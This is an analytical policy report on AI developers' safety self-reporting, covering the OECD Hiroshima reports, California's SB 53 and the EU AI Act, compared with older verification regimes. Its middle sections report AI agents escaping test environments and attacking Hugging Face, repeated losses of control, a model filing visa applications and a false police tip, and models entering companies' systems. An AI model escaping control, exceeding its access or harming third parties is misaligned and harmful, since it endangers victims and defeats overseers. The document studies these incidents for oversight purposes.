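Bogen and colleagues work mainly at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. They read all 24 reports available by November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the questionnaire, worked for AI companies or followed the subject from civil society. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent the AI industry. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and all three had filed reports, but Bogen and colleagues criticize the reports' contents.

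The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's as the longest. Among the other major developers, OpenAI filed 30 pages, Google 28, Amazon 23 and Anthropic 10. Length was a poor guide to substance. The Canadian firm TELUS Digital filed 43 pages but marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

The reports were also hard to compare because organizations described different things. Thirteen wrote about company-wide policies, ten mixed policies with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A reader comparing how thoroughly two developers test their models might find a general policy in one report and a single model's tests in the other.

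Most organizations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out. A customer could therefore mistake a planned safeguard for one already in place. The reports also contained few numbers. Many described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show how well a safeguard worked.

About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other web pages, which their owners can change or delete. For example, OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers repeatedly to the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI revised that framework in the same month as the report, so a later reader would need to know which version the report refers to.

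Companies under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones. Bogen and colleagues suggest that large developers already publish many documents and prefer to point to those, where they control what readers see. Smaller organizations had less to link to and tended to answer in the questionnaire itself. There were exceptions, such as Microsoft's 60-page report, and a company that submitted a short report may still publish a lot elsewhere. Many small firms, however, said little about who was responsible for safety, and some used the report partly as advertising.

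Outsiders may learn nothing new from some of these reports. The Japanese telecoms company KDDI had a generative AI model draft its answers from public sources within seconds, and staff then checked them. KDDI describes this approach in a handbook by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook*, and recommends it as a way to avoid disclosing secrets. A reader with the same AI model could have produced much of the draft without KDDI's help.

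### How a question produces a vague answer

The vague answers were partly due to how the questions were worded. Bogen and colleagues found that many took the form "Does your organization do X?" and did not ask for specifics. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to reply that they had policies, without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data.

Question 1d, for example, asks whether an organization uses incident reports, including other organizations' reports, "to help identify risks", and allows only a yes or no answer. OpenAI answered "yes". This is very likely true, but a company where one engineer had read one incident report could also truthfully answer "yes". To prove the answer false, someone would have to show that nobody at the company had ever used such a report.

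A version that outsiders could check might read as follows:

*In the last calendar year, how many AI incidents did you record, and how many of them did you learn about from other organizations? How many led you to change a model, a safeguard or a risk assessment? For the three most serious, give the date you learned of the incident, the model affected, and what you changed and when.*

The table compares this wording with both official versions. The answers are invented, except for OpenAI's "yes".

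| Question | Possible answer | What could show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: whether the organization uses incident reports | "Yes" | Proof that it never used one |
| 2026: how it uses them after releasing a model | "Our safety team reviews reports and escalates serious cases" | Records or witnesses showing that the team does not do this |
| Rewritten: how many, and what changed | "We recorded 240, of which 30 came from others. They led to 12 changes, including a new filter on 3 March" | The company's incident log, the organizations that sent the 30 reports, or tests of the filter |

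The rewritten question would need a definition of "incident", or companies would count different things. Readers would also have to avoid treating a high number as a bad result, since a company that looks harder for incidents will find more. A company could still leave incidents out of its log, but an outsider who knew of a missing one could point to it, and an auditor could compare the reported number with the company's records. Publishing totals and dates would rarely help an attacker or reveal a trade secret.

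Qualifying phrases cause a similar problem. Organizations are also asked whether they share information about incidents "as appropriate". OpenAI replied that it does so "when appropriate" and that it balances openness against security and confidentiality. A company that shared nothing all year could give the same answer and say that nothing had been appropriate to share.

OpenAI's report was more informative where it described particular events. It states that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o before its release and had access to versions of the model over several months. Those testers could contradict the account if it were wrong. But the report does not mention the allegation, published in 2024, that the company had compressed its internal testing of the same model into a week. Both accounts could be true, because they concern different tests.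 Someone who relied on the OECD's website would have learned only about the testing that reflected well on the company.

### The benefits that companies report

The OECD's analysis, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, used the first 20 organizations' reports. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says that participants had built up their internal capacity and coordinated better between departments. Announcing the analysis in September 2025, the OECD (2025) went further, saying that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may well be true, but the OECD had not checked the reports, so its analysis could show only that developers said they were taking such steps. A reader who trusts the OECD could easily mistake its summary of developers' claims for the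 OECD's own finding.

Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo and two colleagues interviewed 11 of the first 19 organizations to report, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many said preparing the report had been as valuable as publishing it, according to the OECD's article on the interviews, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Staff had to agree on terms and decide who was responsible for what. Officials who compile biological weapons declarations describe much the same benefit.

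In the handbook, Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer, said its sales teams now had clear material for explaining its safety practices to clients, and SoftBank credited the process with better ethics training and refined rules for using generative AI. These gains are plausible, but the companies reporting them chose to take part and agreed to be quoted. Nobody has compared these companies with similar ones that did not report, and a clearer division of responsibilities does not show that a company's models are safer.

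The companies interviewed also did not know whether to describe one model or the whole company, or whether they were writing for governments, customers or the public. They found the questions long and repetitive, as Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) report in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*. Many said that few people, even inside their own organizations, understood the scheme. Similarly, about half of the respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey had heard of the scheme but did not know it in detail.

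### Should anyone rank the reports?

At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, the researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports. Several participants strongly objected, fearing that simple rankings would discourage companies from reporting and reward those that were best at presenting themselves. Many companies also argued that a score would be unfair if it ignored differences between businesses, such as whether a firm trains large models or builds a product on someone else's. The researchers came to agree with much of this. In their handbook, they write that the reports are not for ranking companies, and that admitting a measure is "not yet implemented" is a sign of honesty.

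The objection has some merit. A score based on how many measures a company described would favour long reports over truthful ones, and a company that admitted a gap could score lower than one that hid it. But the companies that objected had an interest in avoiding unfavourable comparisons, and one of the scheme's official aims is to make their risk measures comparable. Bogen and colleagues point out that if readers cannot tell strong practices from weak ones, the companies with the best practices gain little by reporting.

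The case against ranking doesn't apply to checking, since a reviewer could confirm that a company had hired the outside testers it named without giving it a score. In *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi themselves propose that government agencies and courts act against deceptive reports, and that journalists, academics and civil society help to detect false claims. Bogen and colleagues want companies to state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who audited them, when, and what they found.

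### Easier forms in 2026

The OECD launched the revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. The OECD wanted more small and medium-sized firms to take part. The *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven parts but replaces many open questions with checkboxes, usually followed by space for an explanation. Organizations first say whether they develop models, build applications or use other companies' systems, and each question is marked with the groups it suits. New questions cover AI agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves.

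Several changes should produce better answers. A question about how the organization uses incident reports has replaced the old yes-or-no one. Organizations must also explain who can approve a model's release, what evidence that person needs and which safeguards must be in place. Tick boxes can also be more useful than written descriptions. A company that ticks "independent third-party red teaming" has made a definite claim, whereas a vague description of its "multi-layered testing" might leave readers to assume outsiders took part.

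But the boxes have a serious flaw, because they don't show how many of an organization's models a measure covers. For security during testing, organizations tick every measure that applies to "any AI technologies" they develop or use. A developer with ten models could truthfully tick "isolated and secure test environments" if it had used one for a single model, and its form would show the same tick as that of a developer that used them for all ten. Asking which models each measure covers would fix this with little extra work.

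In the new form, the OECD also asks for links to published test results instead of the results themselves, so readers will still depend on pages that can change. The Paris Declaration's plan to publish test findings in a standard format could fill this gap if the signatories carry it out. In 2025, an updated report replaced the old one, which readers could no longer see. The OECD's website now lists both rounds, so anyone can compare OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 reports.

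Easier filing probably helps small firms, which may otherwise not report at all. The largest developers can write long answers, and their reports will probably become easier to compare, but they may tick boxes and write less. No one has published a comparison of the two rounds yet. The OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026, and could test whether answers have become less specific by counting how many give a number, a date or the name of a model.

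The higher number of reports is weak evidence of better coverage of the most powerful models. Among the major developers, Cohere joined in the second round, but Amazon, which reported in the first, has so far not reported again, and Meta and xAI have never reported. A questionnaire that a small business can complete in an afternoon may also be unsuitable for a company whose models could help someone build a weapon. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, less demanding form for organizations with few resources, which would have let the OECD keep its expectations of everyone else high.

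## California and EU laws that hold AI companies to their own safety statements

A company that misdescribes its safety work to the OECD risks removal from a list, but in California it now risks a lawsuit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, made several of the developers' voluntary practices legal duties. The European Union's AI Act does much the same and also lets a regulator test the models.

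### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The table is based on the law's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

| What a large developer must do | What the law leaves to the developer |
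|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework on ten topics, and follow it | The danger thresholds, the safeguards and the level of detail |
| Summarize its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model | Which tests to run, and whether outsiders take part |
| Send the state a summary of risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months | The schedule, if it proposes another reasonable one |
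| Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it | How hard to look for incidents |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about severe risks or its framework | Statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt |

A developer can weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would have made it harder for companies to loosen their promises quietly, as some did before 2026. A developer may also redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and keeps the full text for five years.

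Nobody has to check these documents. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the legislature left the audit requirement out of SB 53. The new law requires developers to state how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", while managing catastrophic risk would require verified compliance. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

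The law also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who found a problem by chance might not qualify. Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. "Illusion" may be too strong, because California's general labour law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53.

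Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company under the strictest duties. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and $1 million is less than a millionth of that. Fines for multiple violations can add up, and a court finding that a company lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine.

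### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

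The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place at release. OpenAI answered that it did not need them. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said the requirement applied only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

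| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards are necessary | When cybersecurity risk is high | When cybersecurity risk is high and the model has long-range autonomy |
| What decides the case | A risk rating that OpenAI had announced | OpenAI's own judgement of the model's autonomy |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | A violation, if the safeguards were missing | No violation |

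An outsider could settle most of the case from public documents on the first reading, but on the second, almost everything depends on evidence that OpenAI produced. The company said that proxy tests and its own experts had found no long-range autonomy, but that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous.

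The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state appears to have taken no public action under SB 53 over OpenAI's model by early December 2026. Nobody outside the state government therefore knows which reading California would enforce.

SB 53's ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a company that sincerely misread its own rules could still be liable. But a court would first have to decide what the rules required, and a company that wrote them loosely can defend several readings. To show that OpenAI adopted its reading only after the fact, the attorney general would need drafts and internal messages from before the release.

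A sentence like the following (invented) one would have left much less to argue about:

*We will not release a model rated high for cybersecurity until safeguards A, B and C are in place, whether or not it can work autonomously for long periods.*

The state can prove in court that a company broke a specific commitment, but not that it broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Punishing developers for breaking their own rules, without setting a minimum for those rules, therefore gives them a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires little more than that companies "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and legislators could apply the same rule to safety frameworks, though SB 53 does not.

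The Midas Project's second accusation is easier to check. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the organization said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Anyone can check whether those assessments are online, though lawyers could still dispute what OpenAI had promised.

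### Who disclosed the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI then made the attack public itself. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days.

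Anthropic then disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September, all during security tests, and reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its models had entered the systems of real companies (three, according to The Indian Express). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits, lists further cases from the press.

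| Company | Incident | How it came to light | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face in July | The victim told OpenAI, which announced it | July |
| OpenAI | Attempts on other targets, including an Australian government health database and a university library | Press reports | 23 September |
| OpenAI | More than 80 losses of control during testing | OpenAI told the attorney general's office, which published the number | November |
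| Anthropic | Four break-ins during security tests | Anthropic announced them | 30 July to 9 September |
| Anthropic | 20 visa applications in May and August | Anthropic found them in late September and told the State Department | October |
| Anthropic | False tip to the Philadelphia police | Officials gave details that Anthropic's account had left out | October |
| Meta | Entry into another company's systems | Meta confirmed it | Within days of OpenAI's announcement |
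| Google | Entry into three companies' systems | Google confirmed it | September |

British government testers reported a further break-in by an Anthropic model, separate from the four the company had reviewed.

No law required these disclosures, but the companies deserve less credit for disclosing what outsiders already knew. OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the attack secret once Hugging Face had detected it. Anthropic's report of the visa applications is better evidence of openness, because the State Department learned of them from the company.

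The delays, like Anthropic's slowness to notice the visa applications, suggest that the companies did not know what their own models were doing. The attorney general alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Constantin describes a breakout that had gone on for months. A company that does not know what its models are doing can file an honest report that is badly incomplete, much as China's statistics bureau did with coal.

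### Why the incident rule did not apply

None of the July incidents triggered SB 53's disclosure rules, according to a Politico report that Constantin cites. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, each of which can be compared with the Hugging Face attack.

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt, and the agents attacked another company's systems.
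- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. OpenAI lost control, but again nobody was hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

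The fourth kind comes closest, and it depends heavily on the developer's judgement. The developer is the first to decide whether its model was deceiving it or just pursuing a task recklessly. Anthropic, for example, judged that its models had behaved badly in the four incidents it reviewed but found no attempt at concealment. That finding may well be right, but it also bears on whether an incident is reportable, and California has no routine way to check it.

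The 15 days also start only when a developer discovers an incident, so one that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report than one that monitors them well. If the law had covered the visa applications, Anthropic's report on the May application would have been due around mid-October.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California on 21 August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin notes that OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes. The proposal would partly fix the discovery problem, because a developer that failed to look for incidents would break the law. However, OpenAI defined a serious incident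 narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. Neither the visa applications nor the false police tip seems to meet that definition, because the model hacked nobody.

The public will learn little from reports that do qualify. They go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review them, but they are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish only an anonymized summary each year, starting in January 2027. It may share reports with the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. The law does not mention foreign governments, so the Australian officials responsible for a breached health database would have no right under it to see a report about the breach.

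### California investigates OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). None of the bodies that collect the Hiroshima reports or the biological weapons declarations has a similar power.

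According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, but it told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, far more than its public disclosures indicated.

In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public with assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, adds that OpenAI allegedly failed to do the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. No court has ruled on these allegations.

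SB 53 penalizes companies that fail to follow their own frameworks, but the complaint's title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Penalties under the unfair competition law are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53. But the older laws let a court order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53 provides only for fines. They also do not depend on whether anyone died. The four nonprofits also used the unfair competition law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, because private groups cannot sue under SB 53.

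The attorney general learned more through a subpoena than readers had from OpenAI's published documents, but less than he wanted. He began investigating only after the company had announced an attack that the victim already knew about. Such an investigation can add information to a report that is visibly flawed, but it is much less likely to begin when a report shows no obvious problems.

### The EU: full reports to a regulator

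The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and extra duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

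The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives more, and was drafted by independent experts after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

As in California, signatories write their own safety frameworks and choose their own risk levels. The main difference is that they must give the AI Office the framework and, for each new model, a report explaining why the developer thinks the risks are acceptable. The report must include test results and at least five random samples each of the model's inputs and outputs. These samples let the regulator check whether a test was hard enough to be informative, which a summary rarely shows. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already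 shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

| | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer, on points the code lists |
| Who gets the detailed test results | Nobody has to | The AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
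| Power to test the model | None | The AI Office or experts it appoints |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and it can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so a company could be fined for leaving out a test. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and run its own evaluation, which would be verification in the strict sense.

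The size of the fine also affects whether a company has a financial reason to be honest. Suppose that misleading a regulator lets a company with yearly revenue of 20 billion launch a model early and earn an extra 50 million. A single fine of 1 million would not deter it even if detection were certain. A fine of 3% of revenue would be 600 million, which would make honesty more profitable whenever the chance of detection was above about 8%. These are maximum fines, and a regulator may impose much less.

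An attack like the one on Hugging Face also fits the European rules better than California's. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, even if no one dies. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models. A company could argue that it didn't have to report such an attack to the EU until it released the model.

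Most of the leading Western developers signed the code in 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act, but it has to show in some other way that it complies and can expect more questions. The Commission therefore has a remedy when a company does not sign, whereas the OECD has none when Meta and xAI do not take part in its questionnaire.

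After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether the AI Office will use these powers or has the staff to read the reports closely. The reports are largely confidential, and signatories publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce a systemic risk. A developer could give regulators in Brussels and Sacramento different accounts of the same model, and neither would notice unless they compared them. Russia's two figures for HFC-23 show how easily this can happen, even without an intention to deceive.

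### "Trust but verify" and California's next step

New York and Illinois have passed laws like California's. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The institute, a free-market think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

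*Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi and 12 colleagues published through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, defends SB 53 on similar grounds. They say that governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They argue that the law's value will depend on choices California has yet to make, such as how detailed frameworks must be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

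The case for starting with disclosure is reasonable, but the first year gave little support to the idea that SB 53 would supply the evidence. The incidents that changed the debate fell outside its definitions, and the public learned of them through voluntary announcements, journalists and a subpoena. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports the Carnegie group's concern about detail. One of the Carnegie report's writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI. The report states that they did the work before changing jobs, and it criticizes the companies, but clearly few people understand both AI and its regulation.

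Governor Newsom went further on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes recommendations from a state agency advised by four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set mandatory baseline standards for every AI company, in place of the standards each company sets for itself. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and release. They would also have to report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could limit the use of AI to design its successors, and could order a shutdown in an emergency.

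Baseline standards would address the problem seen with GPT-5.3-Codex, because a company could no longer escape a duty by wording it loosely. Independent testing would restore and extend what SB 53 left out. California currently requires neither. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two laws that Newsom signed earlier in the year. SB 813 creates state-approved organizations that can assess AI systems, and courts may consider those assessments if someone later sues a company over harm from its AI. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029, with rules on their independence. Both laws could improve the quality of audits, but neither requires developers to have one.

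The proposals need new legislation, which in California normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed it up. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the decision will fall to his successor. The federal government may intervene. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it. Hashim and colleagues report that in Congress, by contrast, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a federal minimum for AI legislation.

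## Which kinds of review made reports more complete and accurate

California may soon add independent testing to its disclosure rules, and the European Commission can already test models itself. Older reporting systems offer some evidence on whether such powers improve self-reports. The table compares these older systems with the AI schemes and adds two more cases, the reports governments write for United Nations human rights committees and pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India.

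| Reports | Who reviews them | May reviewers ask questions? | May they visit? | Independent measurement | What follows a bad report | Effect on completeness and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons forms | Nobody | Other governments may | Only by invitation | None | Usually nothing | More reports, no evidence of better ones |
| Nuclear declarations | IAEA inspectors | Yes | Yes, more widely since 1997 | Samples, satellite images | Referral to the Security Council | Inspectors exposed North Korea's false figures, and wider duties helped bring out South Korea's omission |
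| Syria's chemical weapons declaration | OPCW team | Yes | Yes, but Assad's government obstructed visits | Samples | Loss of some treaty rights | About 20 amendments under Assad, with weapons still hidden |
| New START declarations | The other country | Yes | 18 times a year | Satellites | Talks, or the loss of the other side's data | No publicly known false warhead count while inspections lasted |
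| Industrialized countries' emissions inventories | Foreign experts | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Under Kyoto, corrected figures and suspension from trading; under Paris, advice | Better documentation, little change in totals |
| CFC-11 and HFC-23 reports | Scientists and a technical panel | Mainly by publishing the mismatch | No | Air samples | Publicity, then action by the home government | CFC-11 emissions fell; HFC-23 reports are still far below measurements |
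| Human rights reports | Expert committees | Yes, usually in person | Not in this review | None, but outside groups file their own accounts | Public criticism | More candid over time, truthfulness unknown |
| Gujarat pollution audits, reformed version | Randomly assigned auditors | Yes | Yes | Re-checks of a fifth of readings | Penalties for the plant, lower pay for the auditor | About 80% fewer false passes |
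| Hiroshima Process reports | Nobody checks the content | The OECD may | No | None | Removal from a list | More reports, quality not yet studied |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, for incident reports only | The attorney general may | Not routinely | None | Fine of up to $1 million | Too early to tell |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Yes | It may test the model | Its own tests | Fine of up to 3% of revenue | Too early to tell |

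### What help, questions, access and penalties changed

Reminders and help bring in more reports. The number of states that had never filed a biological weapons form fell by almost half during five years of training and easier filing. A country's wealth and its neighbors' example also seem to matter. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020), a study of human rights reporting, found that richer countries were more likely to report, as were countries in regions where most others did. None of these factors gives a government a reason to disclose something it is hiding.

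Expert questioning mostly improves documentation. Pulles cited the growing length of the reports that accompany climate inventories as a sign of this. Length is weak evidence, as the Hiroshima reports showed, but it fits the experience of other reviewers. Questions are also more useful if the next reviewer knows the answers. Hanle and colleagues recommended a single searchable record of past findings, which would let each new team see what a government had and had not fixed.

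In these cases, proof of deliberate falsehoods came from defectors, samples, photographs, air measurements or site searches, never from questions alone. Measurement and site access also reveal different things. Air samples revealed illegal CFC-11 production but not the factories responsible, while visits to declared buildings missed Iraq's weapons programme. New START used both satellites and inspectors.

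Penalties led governments to correct their reports when accurate reporting required little sacrifice. Greece only had to reorganize how it prepared its inventory, while Assad's government would have had to give up weapons it was still using. Exposing problems in the HFC-23 figures without imposing a penalty has done little to improve them, although destroying the gas is cheap.

### Decades of questions about human rights

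The human rights treaties provide the longest record of what happens when experts repeatedly question the same governments. A government that joins one of the main treaties usually has to report every two to five years on how it is carrying out the treaty. A committee of independent experts reads the report and invites officials to Geneva for two or three sessions of three hours each. One member lists missing information and earlier recommendations on which the government has made no progress.

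Campaign groups and national human rights bodies may send their own accounts, which committee members use to challenge the official one. The committee then publishes its recommendations, though during the 1980s a Soviet-led group of members blocked it from doing so for individual countries. Most commentators think the recommendations are not legally binding.

Creamer and Simmons read all the state reports, dated from 1977 to 2014, filed under four treaties on civil and political rights, discrimination against women, torture, and children's rights. Each report got a quality score for how willing the government was to admit shortcomings and describe specific steps to fix them. Reports after a country's first also got a responsiveness score for how well they addressed the committee's previous recommendations.

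States admitted very little in their early reports. Average quality rose over the following decades, although the reports on children's rights and on civil and political rights were partial exceptions in later years. Responsiveness improved under all four treaties, but it tended to lag in the reports on civil and political rights.

This is better evidence than the yearly count of biological weapons forms, because someone read and graded the reports. But the quality score measures candour, and a candid report can still be false or incomplete. A government could score well by admitting that its prisons were overcrowded and announcing a building programme, while leaving out the torture in them. Nobody checked the reports against prison conditions when scoring them.

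The rising averages also don't show that review caused the improvement, because the group of states that report changes from year to year. Suppose ten states file reports that score 0.4 and another ten file reports that score 0.8, for an average of 0.6. If five of the weaker reporters stop filing, the average rises to 0.67 without any report getting better.

Other things changed over the same period. The UN set up a human rights office in 1993, which later standardized the reporting guidelines and trained officials. Some committees also began sending governments a list of questions in advance and accepting the answers as the report. Reports produced this way are almost bound to be responsive, and Creamer and Simmons acknowledge that the procedure reinforced the trend. They also say they did not run causal tests of how they think reporting works, such as through peer pressure on officials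 and learning from other countries.

In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons link reporting under the torture convention to less torture, and argue that reporting gives people inside a country information they can use to press their government. States that reported did not start out with more respect for human rights than states that didn't, which answers the simplest objection, that only well-behaved governments take part.

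A harder objection to answer is that a country that has just got rid of a dictator may write a franker report and torture fewer people for the same reason, whether or not a committee in Geneva reviews it. In an earlier article, Creamer and Simmons found that democratic governments, especially new ones, tended to file better reports on torture. Their statistical methods try to separate the effects of review from those of democratization, but they had no comparison group of countries randomly left out of review.

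Their article also describes a case closer to that of AI companies. A US law required companies to disclose each year whether certain minerals they used came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. In the first reports, companies typically said they could not tell. Some then began to trace their supplies, and outside auditors learned to certify sources as conflict-free. Vague first reports, like the Hiroshima ones, may therefore improve if companies have to keep answering the same question, although the mineral reports were required by law.

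### Factory audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to get honest reports comes from an experiment with auditors in Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to be technically qualified and recertified every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

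The factories still chose and paid the auditors. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

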